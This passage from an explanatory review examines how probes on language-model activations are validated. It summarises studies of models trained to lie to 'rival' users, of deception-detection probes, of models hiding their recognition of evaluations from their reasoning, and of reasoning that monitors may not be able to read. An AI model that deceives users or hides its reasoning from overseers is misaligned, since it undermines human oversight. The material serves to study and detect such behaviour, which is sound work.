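Their causal checks did not settle the matter either. Steering had failed, so they ran an exploratory experiment that took the activations from just before one candidate's name and inserted them before another's. The model then wrote the inserted candidate's name 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% for activations from a random position, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. Inserting activations can therefore change which candidate the model names next without changing its conclusion. This doesn't identify a separate decision signal, because the full activations just before a name naturally contain what the model needs to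 write it.

### What the objection changes

Han and colleagues write that their result changes "the inference, not the measurement". The final letter can still be read early on easy questions, and the forced answers support this without a probe. The "New World Order" case is also hard to explain by saying that the probe follows the next option to be mentioned. The model went through the options three times, so such a probe should have moved from one to another, but the probe's reading stayed on B.

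The objection is more serious for shifts in the middle of the reasoning. In the Python case, the probe's reading changed around the time the text turned to a different option. Boppana and colleagues interpret this as a change of belief, but the probe may have detected the option the model was about to name. Training a second probe to predict which option the text will mention next would help distinguish these explanations.

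An early probe reading is also not enough to support their claim that the model is already committed, because Cox and colleagues found that later text can override an early judgement. In the Python case, the probe assigned 90% confidence to an option that the model later rejected.

### A step-by-step comparison with the text

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, ran a broader test on nine open models and seven collections of questions. After each reasoning step, they applied the logit lens, which multiplies the activations by the matrix that normally turns the top layer's output into token scores. This gave a probability for the correct answer as the next token. They treated the model as committed to that answer if the probability exceeded 0.3, and checked whether the text had stated it yet.

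Suppose the reasoning has six steps, the probability passes 0.3 at step 2 and the text first states the answer at step 5. The two measures agree at steps 1, 5 and 6, so the alignment is 50%. Alignment averaged 61.9% over all models and collections and ranged from 4.4% to 91.6%.

Li, Yang and colleagues detected 168,302 mismatches and classed 58.0% of them as "confabulated steps", which they describe as text written after the model has committed to an answer. The text in such a step may still be correct. Their formal criterion is looser than this description, because it requires only a mismatch and a nearly constant probability. A step would also qualify if the text had already stated the answer and the probability stayed low. However, in a sample of 1,704 confabulated steps that they checked, the model's committed answer never changed during the step.

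They also tested whether these steps mattered. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher when they cut the reasoning at a confabulated step and forced an answer than when they cut it at a random step. But they had chosen the confabulated step with the highest probability for the correct answer, which favours a correct result. The advantage over neighbouring steps was only 2.8 points, and it disappeared on GPQA-Diamond and on competition mathematics. This agrees with Boppana and colleagues' finding that reasoning is less performative on hard questions.

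A better test replaced one step of the reasoning with unrelated text from another response and kept the rest. Replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which could be chance, while replacing a neighbouring or random step lowered it by about 2 points. The confabulated steps therefore seem to have contributed less to the answer than other steps, although no single step contributed much.

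Han and colleagues' objection applies especially to the logit lens, because it reads the activations as a prediction of the next token. On ProsQA, a set of planning problems, the models solved almost none of the problems without reasoning and more than 94% with it, yet on some of them the logit lens indicated a committed answer from the first step. If the models could settle the answer that early, they should have solved more of the problems without reasoning. The logit lens may instead have detected a name that the model was considering.

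The study also relies on ProsQA for one of its broader claims, that written reasoning helps most where it is least aligned with the activations. The correlation between alignment and the gain from reasoning was −0.42 across all the collections, but without ProsQA it was +0.09 and not statistically significant.

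## What a probe should be checked against

A probe learns to predict the labels it is trained on, and a good test score shows only that it predicts those labels well. Cox and colleagues used the model's own final answers as labels, but a probe trained on correct answers, human judgements or the text of the reasoning can score equally well and support a different claim.

### Six targets for one comment

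Suppose a forum's rules count any demand to leave as harmful, and a moderator writes "Nobody here wants you. Find another forum." The prompt includes an instruction to label moderators' comments harmless. The model writes that the comment is blunt advice, but then labels it "harmful". When someone later asks whether it finds the comment harmful, it answers no.

| Target | Value for this comment | Question a matching probe answers |
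|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Harmful, under the forum's rules | Do the activations contain information about the right label? |
| Human label | Harmless, because three of five annotators took it as a joke | What would people call the comment? |
| Instruction | Harmless, because a moderator wrote it | Which label did the prompt ask for? |
| Model's account of itself | Harmless | What will the model say if someone asks? |
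| Label drawn from the chain of thought | Harmless, because the text calls it blunt advice | Which label does the written justification support? |
| Behaviour | Harmful | Which label will the model give? |

With only two classes, some of the targets a probe could be checked against must agree on any one comment. A probe that scores this comment as harmful matches both the correct answer and the model's behaviour, and only a comment that the model labels wrongly could show which of the two the probe matches. Behaviour also needs a precise definition, because the label a model gives directly can differ from the one it gives after reasoning.

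### Targets that coincide in training

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game that shows what happens when two targets agree on every training example. The system prompt states a secret value, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1." A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, using a code that changes on every trial. If L means 0 and K means 1, the labels are:

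| Label | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |
| Model's actual answer | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

On ally trials, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe trained on these trials to predict the truth is therefore identical to one trained to predict the prescribed answer, and the data can't show which of the two it has learned.

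On rival trials, the truth and the prescribed answer are opposite labels, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must sum to 1. If the probe scores a rival trial with a flag of 1 higher than one with a flag of 0, it ranks the pair correctly for the truth and incorrectly for the prescribed answer. If it scores the pair the other way round, the reverse is true, and a tie counts as half for both. Suppose two trials with a flag of 1 score 0.2 and 0.6, and two with a flag of 0 score 0.5 and 0.9. Only one of the four pairs, 0.6 and 0.5, is in the right order for the truth, so the AUROC is 0.25 for the truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

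Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B on the game until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials over three training runs. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same test activations. Someone who took the first probe for a truth detector might therefore wrongly conclude that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

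The second probe had the advantage of about twice as many training examples (700 against roughly 350), including rival trials labelled with the truth. A developer who does not yet know when a model lies would not have those labels. The comparison shows that the true value was still decodable. Because the two probes' training data differed, it does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the two targets.

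The prompt stated the value, so the probe may also have read a retained copy of that text. In a harder version, the model had to infer the value by comparing two quantities. The score of a probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma 2 9B and then rose to 1.000, which makes simple copying less likely. However, no model reliably deceived rivals in the harder version.

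The score also does not show that the model used the information. When Jayabahu steered the trained Gemma model along the second probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. Stronger steering changed many answers in Qwen2.5 14B, but it added the same amount on every trial, so it may just have favoured one answer.

The game can show whether a probe tracks the truth or the instruction, but not whether it tracks the instruction or the model's behaviour. Gemma always gave rivals the prescribed answer, so a probe that tracked the instruction would have scored the same as one that tracked the model's actual answer. Only trials in which the model did not follow the instruction could distinguish the two.

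Ordinary held-out tests do not reveal the problem either. Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one fitted on one version of the prompt and the other on a reference version. Both classified every held-out ally trial from the first version correctly, but on the same rival trials their AUROCs for the truth were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively.

The same ambiguity affects probes that researchers train on pairs of prompts, one asking for honesty and one for deception. The training label is the instruction, but people may read the score as a sign of lying. If the two prompts are equally common, the instruction and the lying agree in a share of cases equal to

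½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive],

where each d is the rate at which the model lies under that prompt, counting only questions on which the deceptive prompt calls for a lie. Llama 3.1 8B lied 11.8% of the time under the honest prompt and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the two labels agreed in (0.882 + 0.688)/2, or 78.5%, of cases. Gemma 2 9B obeyed both prompts every time, which made the labels identical.

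In another test, Jayabahu inserted prewritten responses that stated no value and so could not be lies. The probes were detecting the deceptive instruction rather than lying, and their AUROC was still at least 0.989, or 0.66 to 0.95 when the test used new trials and new wordings.

### Correct answers and the model's own judgement

A probe trained to detect correct answers can instead track whether the model judges an answer correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this on four models with up to 14 billion parameters. For each question, Lu drew eight answers from the model, chose one right and one wrong, and asked the model to judge whether each was correct. Lu took the activations from the last token of each answer, before asking for this judgement.

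The model usually endorses right answers and rejects wrong ones, so correctness and endorsement are hard to tell apart. A probe for correctness should therefore be checked on cases where they differ, and it should score right answers that the model rejects higher than wrong answers that it endorses.

Lu trained probes on mathematics and tested them on questions about film actors, and then did the reverse. In all eight comparisons, the probes tended to score wrong answers the model had endorsed above right answers it had rejected (AUROC 0.567 to 0.874), even though the training labels contained nothing about the model's judgement.

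Lu kept only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and only confident judgements, so the results do not show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use. The probes were simple differences of averages, and a more complex probe might separate the two signals. Still, a developer who used simple probes like these to catch errors could miss the ones the model is confident about.

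### Matching people better than the judge does

Human labels raise a similar question when the model is a judge. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a set of answer pairs where the worse answer looks better. They ran each judge with the answers in both orders and averaged the results. They trained probes on the judges' activations to predict which answer people had preferred.

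| Method | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Judges' verdicts | 0.456 |
| Choosing the shorter answer | 0.799 |
| Probe | 0.846 |
| Probe after removing surface features | 0.686 |
| The same probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.507 |

Length alone predicts most of the human labels on this benchmark, so the probe could have scored well just by detecting the shorter answer. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. The probe still scored 0.686, which suggests that the activations also contain information about quality, although the score may reflect surface features they did not measure.

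They describe the difference between the probe and the verdicts as a gap between a judge's internal representations and its output. A probe that read the judge's decisions perfectly would match the verdicts, and so would agree with people only 45.6% of the time. This probe agrees with people 84.6% of the time, so it must contradict the verdict on at least 39% of the pairs. That makes it a poor measure of the judge's decisions as shown by its behaviour, and its agreement with people does not show that the judge had chosen the better answer internally before giving the wrong verdict.

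The probe can beat the judge because it is trained on labels from people. The activations contain much information about both answers, and the probe learns to combine it in the way that best predicts human preferences. The judge's later layers may never combine it that way.

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims:

- **Decodable:** a probe can predict the human label from the activations.
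- **Causally influential:** changing the activations changes the verdict.
- **Actually used:** the judge used the information that the probe reads to reach its verdict.

They support the first claim with probes and the second with interventions on 41 judges. The interventions replaced a judge's activations with those from a run in which the two answers were swapped. The earliest layer at which this changed the verdict was, at the median, 58% of the way through the model. They do not claim to have shown the third, and evidence for the first two does not establish it, because the activations that change the verdict may contain many things besides the signal the probe reads. How early an intervention could change a judge's verdict had almost no relation to how much its probe improved on that verdict (rank correlation 0.06).

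The probe can still be useful to someone who wants better labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small model on preferences labelled in three ways and tested it against human labels. In the most favourable case, its accuracy was 46.3% when trained on the judge's verdicts, 78.7% on the probe's labels and 82.5% on human labels. Human labels are the right target for that purpose, though not for explaining a verdict. They are also noisy, since on another benchmark, MT-Bench, people agreed with each other only 64.6% of the time, while the probe agreed with the human labels 75.6% of the time.

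Probes gave no advantage on two tasks in which judges scored single answers against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted this, because there was no second answer whose length or position could bias the judge. But the test is weak, because the judges' scores (correlations of −0.006 and 0.013) and the probes' scores (0.017 and −0.053) were both almost uncorrelated with the human scores. The activations may have lacked the relevant information.

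### Checking a probe without asking the model

It is easy to ask a model about its state, but asking may change that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied this in *Don't Ask*, using probes for four states, which they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They ran eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters through 100 conversations each. After every response, they asked for a rating such as "how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9", then removed the question before the conversation continued. They calculated the rating as the mean of the digits 0 to 9, each weighted by its probability.

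They wanted to judge the ratings by the probes, so they could not use the ratings to validate the probes. Instead, they ran two other tests. In the first, they generated two responses by steering the model in opposite directions along each probe's direction, then asked another model which response sounded happier, more interested and so on. It chose the expected response 63% to 97% of the time, with a median of 82%. In the second, they told the model to respond in, for example, the happiest or saddest way possible, and removed that instruction before taking the probe reading. The scores differed in the expected direction for all 32 combinations of model and state, and 31 of the differences were statistically significant.

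The ratings did poorly when checked against independently validated probes. Where a probe and a rating had a significant positive association, the probe's score before the question explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in the rating, and its score after the question explained 13.6%. The question moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations relative to the start of the model's next ordinary response, and a question about the length of the last response moved it just as far.

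If Martorell and Bianchi had validated the probes against the ratings, they would have favoured readings taken after the question. Those readings could reflect a state the question had created, or the number the model was about to write. The same problem could arise if a model labels a comment and someone then asks whether the model found it harmful.

Martorell and Bianchi's tests also have limits. The second uses the instruction as its target, so a probe could pass by detecting the style the instruction produced. They acknowledge that their probes may measure the emotion expressed in the text instead of a separate internal state. They also used only one wording per state and did not let the models reason before giving a rating.

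### Labels taken from the reasoning

Written reasoning is another convenient source of labels, because a researcher can have a language model read and sort thousands of responses. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) takes its labels from individual reasoning steps, such as whether a step in a school mathematics problem adds, subtracts or multiplies. Such labels are suitable for testing whether the activations contain what is written in the step. They would not show that the network found its answer by multiplying, since the written multiplication could justify an answer it already had.

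Suppose a hint changes the label in 30 of 100 responses, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 30. One probe flags all 30 responses, and another flags only the 10 that mention the hint. Grading the probes against the reasoning would give the second a perfect score and count 20 of the first probe's flags as false alarms. But the hint changed the label in all 30 responses, so the first probe is correct and the second misses 20 cases. Using the reasoning as ground truth would therefore select the worse probe. Training a probe on the reasoning causes the same problem, because the 20 responses that don't mention the hint would be marked as unaffected by it.

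*Drop the Act* (2026) uses a target closer to behaviour. It trains probes to detect performative reasoning, using labels based on forced answers, and reports AUROCs between 0.924 and 0.991 on four kinds of task. A separate language model judges the reasoning without seeing the probe scores or the training labels, so its judgements can differ from the probes' results. Forced answers are also an imperfect basis for labels, because a model may be able to produce an answer before it has settled on one.

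The choice of target can even reverse a trend. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on whether Claude models recognise that they are being evaluated. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the rate at which the model spontaneously mentioned being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, but the rate at which it identified an evaluation when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. Neither measure settles what the model had recognised while it was working, because it may recognise an evaluation without mentioning it, or recognise it only when asked.

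Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a better target. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to leave any mention of the evaluation out of its reasoning. The symbol's frequency changed with the prompt as intended. On a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers normally, in 94.3% when they told the model in the prompt that it was being evaluated, and in none when they told it that it was not.

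They then tested ten probes built on the original model, which had never learned what the symbol meant. The best probe was trained on labels taken from remarks in the original model's reasoning. It predicted the symbol with a median AUROC of 0.661 across four test sets, and was close to chance on two of them.

This does not prove that the labels from the reasoning were at fault. The probes had to transfer from the original model to the retrained one, and four probes trained on contrasting prompts did worse, with medians of 0.45 to 0.56. The symbol mostly followed signs of a test question, while the labels for the best probe included remarks about the intent behind a request. The symbol is also partly another kind of self-report, because the model learned to use it to signal recognition.

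A model's remarks about being evaluated may also be a poor guide to its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which such remarks had little effect on the behaviour of open-weight reasoning models. It also describes training that made models behave more safely on benchmarks, though the models made no such remarks.

### The case for using the reasoning anyway

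In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) defend labels drawn from the chain of thought, at least for current models. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. They argue that a case is generally unambiguous to label if the model writes that it intends to deceive a user. Current models are also much less capable when they cannot write out their thoughts, so a complicated deception should usually show in the text. The most sophisticated examples they knew of all relied on written reasoning, although they note that researchers might have missed any that did not.

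A written plan to deceive is good evidence of deception, but the absence of one is weaker evidence of honesty. Smith and colleagues point out that if researchers label every case without a written plan as honest, they cannot tell whether a probe detects deception in general or only deception that the model puts into words. A probe could score well on such data simply by responding to words about deceiving.

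They also expect the labels to become less reliable, because future models may be able to plan a deception within a single forward pass, encode their reasoning so that a monitor cannot read it, or reason without natural language at all. Kahn's report that OpenAI's Astra runs some of its layers in a loop suggests that reasoning without natural language has begun on a small scale.

The defence is weak even now for most everyday labels, such as the label on a one-line insult, because the model can probably choose them without writing any reasoning first.

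### What behaviour leaves open

A probe that is supposed to predict a label is naturally checked against the model's behaviour, but Smith and colleagues argue that behaviour may not be enough to establish what a model believes or intends. They compare the problem to a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. The dog would behave the same way whether it was trying to make its owner believe that it needed the toilet or had learned only that whining opens the door.

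Role-play creates a similar ambiguity. In one test of honesty, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents and has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but also described its posture and facial expression, as if writing fiction. The test counts the answer as dishonest, though the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone. When Smith and colleagues told the model it could stop role-playing, it almost always dropped the character.

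Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept to that identity and was hard to persuade otherwise. They think the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, it was not lying when it called itself Qwen, but a researcher who assumed it still believed it was Gemini would have labelled the answer deceptive.

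Smith and colleagues explain the difficulty through the connection between beliefs, desires and actions. Knowing two of them often lets us infer the third. If a hungry dog ignores a covered bowl, it probably does not believe there is food inside. Hunger and fear are usually safe assumptions about what an animal wants, but with language models, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain. A chatbot's actions are also mostly statements, so when two of them conflict, there may be no independent action to show which one it believes.

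They leave open the possibility of studying beliefs. In their view, a model has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict its behaviour, including in situations different from the original. They suggest that measuring behaviour without making claims about mental states may be a promising practical approach, though it would not strictly be deception detection.

A probe for harmfulness labels can take that approach, since it only has to predict whether the model will answer "harmful". Showing that it measures the model's belief about the comment requires more evidence. If the model labels a moderator's comment harmless, it may have judged the comment harmless or just followed the instruction about moderators. A researcher could remove the instruction and see whether the label and the probe's score change together. If the label became "harmful" while the probe's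 score stayed the same, the probe would not be tracking the label. If both changed, the probe could be tracking the instruction, a belief changed by the instruction, or the coming answer. The researcher would need cases in which the model disobeys the instruction to distinguish between these.

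## How to measure a probe's agreement with behaviour

A probe agrees with a model's behaviour if it predicts the labels the model actually gives, on comments that played no part in training the probe. To measure this, a researcher can follow six steps:

1. Choose the behaviour, which can be the direct label, the reasoned label or a later action, such as removing the comment.
2. Run the model several times on each comment and record how often it gives each label.
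3. Fix the token and the layer at which the probe reads the activations.
4. Train the probe on some comments and test it on others, keeping all the runs on a comment together.
5. Score simpler methods on the same test comments.
6. Change the inputs and check whether the probe's predictions change when the labels do.

### Repeated runs and the best possible score

Each behaviour needs its own labels. A model that has a tool for removing comments may say a comment is harmful but not remove it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) therefore trains one probe to predict whether a model needs a tool and another to predict whether it calls one.

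Measuring agreement requires several runs per comment, because the software picks tokens at random and the label can change between runs. Suppose a model labels a comment harmful in 14 of 20 runs. A probe that reads the activations before the reasoning gets the same input every time, so it makes the same prediction for all 20 runs and can match at most 14. If the more common label accounts for 92% of runs on the average comment, such a probe can match at most 92% of the labels, and one that matches 90% is already close to that limit. A probe that reads later can match more, because by then the activations differ between runs.

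### Choosing the token and the layer

A late reading can also make the probe's task too easy, because the text may already contain the answer. Sarfati and colleagues saw this with GLM-4.7-Flash, which forecast news events and stated how likely its answers were to be right. A probe trained to predict whether an answer was right had an AUROC of 0.768, compared with 0.669 for the model's stated probability. But the reasoning often contained a draft of the answer. On 423 responses without a draft, the probe's lead shrank from 0.099 to 0.055, which could have been chance.

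Jayabahu points out that leaving out the last tokens of a response can keep a probe from reading the output, but it cannot separate two targets that have the same label in every training example.

Researchers often try a probe at many layers and report the best result. If they choose the layer by its score on the test data, the reported score tends to be too high. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, chose the layer using only the training data. Their models judged whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. For the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, this selected layer 18 in all 30 rounds of testing, and the probe's AUROC of 0.964 was almost the same as without this precaution.

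### When an early probe misses the reasoned label

If the prompts for direct and reasoned labels are identical up to the end of the comment, a researcher can compare one probe reading, taken at the comment's last token, with both labels. Suppose the model changes its label on 40 of 200 comments when it reasons first. A probe that predicts every direct label correctly will match only 160 of the reasoned labels, or 80%.

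The mismatch identifies the 40 comments where the reasoning may have mattered. Some of the labels may have changed by chance, so the researcher should also check how often the direct label changes between runs.

A second probe, trained on the reasoned labels but read at the same token, can help explain why the labels changed. If it predicts the changes, they were foreseeable from the comment. This would happen if, for example, the model always judged sarcastic comments more leniently after reasoning. If it fails, the label may have depended on something that arose while the model was reasoning, such as an argument that appeared only in that run, or the probe may be too weak.

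In their tool-calling experiments, Esakkiraja and colleagues used a probe to read the model's decision before the reasoning and again at the end. The two readings matched more than 80% of the time, and the later one matched the model's action almost perfectly. The reasoning is most likely to have changed the decision in the cases where the readings differed, which were fewer than a fifth of the total.

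### Keeping related cases together

Twenty runs on each of 200 comments give 4,000 labels but only 200 different readings from before the reasoning. If runs on the same comment appear in both the training and test data, a probe can score well by memorising the comment. Near-copies, such as one insult posted to several users, cause the same problem.

Villuri and colleagues took their problems from 30 logical structures, each written out for 20 topics. In each round, they trained the probe on 29 structures and tested it on the one left out. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole structures, because 40 problems with the same structure provide less evidence than 40 unrelated ones.

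### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose a probe and a model label 200 test comments as follows:

| | Model: harmful | Model: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: harmful | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Probe: harmless | 8 | 142 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The probe and the model agree on 32 + 142 = 174 of the 200 comments, a rate of 0.87. But the model labels 160 of the comments harmless, so a probe that labelled every comment harmless would agree with it at a rate of 0.80 without detecting anything.

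Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, if the probe and the model gave out their labels independently but as often as they do now. The probe labels 0.25 of the comments harmful and the model labels 0.20 harmful, so

pₑ = 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.65.

Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the probe achieves:

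κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.87 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.63.

For the probe that labels everything harmless, the chance agreement is also 0.80, so kappa is 0. A perfect probe has a kappa of 1.

Unlike AUROC, kappa depends on the probe's threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold removes 10 of the 18 false alarms but also loses 4 of the 32 correct detections. Agreement rises to 0.90 and kappa to about 0.68, although the ranking of the comments has not changed. The researcher should therefore set the threshold before looking at the test data. Reporting the two kinds of error separately also helps. In the table, the probe misses 8 of the 40 comments that the model labels harmful, and 18 of its 50 detections are false alarms.

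### Comments where the model and people disagree

A probe with a kappa of 0.63 might be tracking the human labels instead of the model's, since the two usually agree. Suppose the model's label differs from the human label on 30 of the 200 comments. With two classes, the probe must match either the model or the human label on each of those 30. If it matches the model on 21 of them (70%), it seems to track the model, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 83%.

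Adding more comments of this kind would narrow the interval, but kappa should still come from an ordinary sample. Before training their probes, Han and colleagues set a minimum of 150 cases for a comparison, and they judged a set of 61 too small to support a conclusion.

This check is necessary even when the researcher knows which labels the probe was trained on. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 85.0% of the questions correctly and the probe for the correct option answered 85.2% correctly. This probe picked the same option as the model on 98.0% of the questions, so it must have repeated most of the model's mistakes.

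On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the same kind of probe was right on 76.3% of the questions and the model on 56.7%. They agreed on 62.1%. A probe trained on correct answers can therefore agree closely with the model on one set of questions and often disagree with it on another.

### Simpler methods as baselines

A probe's high score means little if a simpler method does as well. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two probes scored below a simple rule based on length in all 20 runs of one comparison. Villuri and colleagues' probe did much better than its text-only baselines, with an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.759 for a measure of shared words and 0.642 for a classifier that used a separate text-encoding model.

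Another model's activations are a stricter baseline. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used the model's own activations, and others used activations from a different model given the same question. The other model's activations worked just as well on mathematics, and for two of the three models they also worked just as well on factual questions.

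The two models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A probe could therefore predict one model's success from whatever made the question easy for the other. On questions that only one model got right, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics.

A researcher studying harmfulness could similarly try to predict one model's labels from another model's activations. If that works as well as using the first model's own activations, the original probe may just be detecting features of the comment. The best test cases are comments that the two models label differently, but they should not be the only training data, because the models' labels on them are always opposites and a probe could detect one model's label and reverse it to get the other's. Ashuach and colleagues avoided this by training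 on all the questions.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Another check is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels. If it still beats chance on new comments, the test has a fault, such as the same comment appearing in both the training and test data. As with Boppana and colleagues' random labels, a result at chance does not show how much the probe can memorise.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a control that measures memorisation. They studied probes that identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising the tag for each word, which helps on the test because the same words recur there.

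A linear probe on ELMo reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, whose tags have no linguistic meaning. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's high part-of-speech score is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network did nearly as well on the control task.

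A control should account for any shortcut that could raise a probe's score. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether activations taken from a chain of thought will lead to a correct answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early positions lead to correct answers more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. The real probes exceeded this control's AUROC by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

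### Removing articles from a forecaster's prompt

Sarfati and colleagues tested whether a probe's score changes when the behaviour does. They used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model that takes a question and usually several news articles, writes out its reasoning, and gives an answer with a probability that the answer is right. Their probe estimated the same probability from the model's activations. The probe's estimates and the model's written probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well, but the model was overconfident. When it gave a probability of about 0.93, its answers were right only 70% of the time.

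They removed one article at a time, which gave 1,303 comparisons on 354 questions. For each version of the prompt, they averaged the stated probability over three responses. They counted a removal as high-impact if this average changed by more than 0.05. They also compared how much the wording of the reasoning changed after a removal with how much it changed between reruns of the original prompt.

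In 107 of the 460 high-impact cases, or 23%, the reasoning changed no more than it did between reruns. Over all the removals, the change in the reasoning had a rank correlation of only 0.215 with the change in the stated probability. The corresponding figure for the probe's score was 0.565, and the score moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 83.6% of cases. In the 107 cases where the reasoning stayed the same, it still moved in the right direction 78.5% of the time. (The figures of 0.565 and 83.6% also include 489 cases from the next experiment, so the two correlations are not exactly comparable.)

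In that experiment, Sarfati and colleagues inserted one misleading article into each of 489 prompts. On 81.2% of the questions, the model followed the article and cited it. On 14.7%, it mentioned the article but resisted it. It followed the article without mentioning it on only 12 questions, or 2.9% of those where it followed the article.

This rate is far below the 23% for removed articles, but the two rates measure different things. For an inserted article, a language model checked whether any of three responses cited it. For a removed article, the test was whether the wording changed, which might miss one altered sentence in a long text. The reasoning may also have cited the article before it was removed, in which case the model had not concealed the article's influence.

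Sarfati and colleagues trained the probe to predict whether answers were correct, not whether the model was hiding something, although they describe it as a lie detector. An article can affect both the correctness of the answer and the model's confidence. When the articles contained the answer, the model was right 86% to 94% of the time, compared with 26% to 33% otherwise. Removing such an article should therefore lower both the probe's score and the stated probability. A rule that only checked whether the removed article contained the answer might predict many of the same changes. However, the probe's training data did not include the stated probabilities, so it had not simply learned to copy them.

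They also made a larger model, EF-32B, answer without reasoning. On 67% of the test questions, this forced answer matched the answer the model gave most often with reasoning. The figures for two other sets were 64% and 56%. The probabilities it stated with and without reasoning were also very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the test questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it just 4% of the time.

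The larger model's forced answer matched its usual reasoned answer 67% of the time. The smaller model's reasoned runs gave the most common answer at most 66% of the time. If the larger model varies as much, its forced answer matches the usual reasoned answer about as often as another reasoned run would, so a 67% match would be consistent with Sarfati and colleagues' claim that the forecasts are "largely fixed before reasoning begins". They used the forced answers to decide when the model could skip its reasoning, which cut token use by 30% to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

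### Removing the direction that the probe reads

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, delete the information that a probe reads, to test whether the model uses it. They train a linear probe, remove its direction from the activations, and repeat until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common class. For a single direction w, the formula is

x′ = x − (x · w / |w|²) w.

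With the earlier toy values, w = (2, −2) and x = (3, 1), x · w is 4 and |w|² is 8. Subtracting (x · w / |w|²)w, which here is half of w, from x gives x′ = (2, 2). The same calculation makes x′ · w = 0 for any activation, so the probe then gives every activation the same output.

They applied the method to BERT, an older language model that predicts words in a sentence. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions:

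| Information removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, original | Information removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes could detect all three properties, but removing the information about phrases did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used this information at an earlier layer. Across the six properties they studied, a probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing the property mattered.

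For the forum comments, a researcher could remove the probe's direction from the model's activations, count how many labels change, and compare that with the number that change when random directions are removed. If few labels change, the model may still be using the information, either in a form that a linear probe cannot detect or from tokens where the researcher did not remove it.

### When a probe adds nothing

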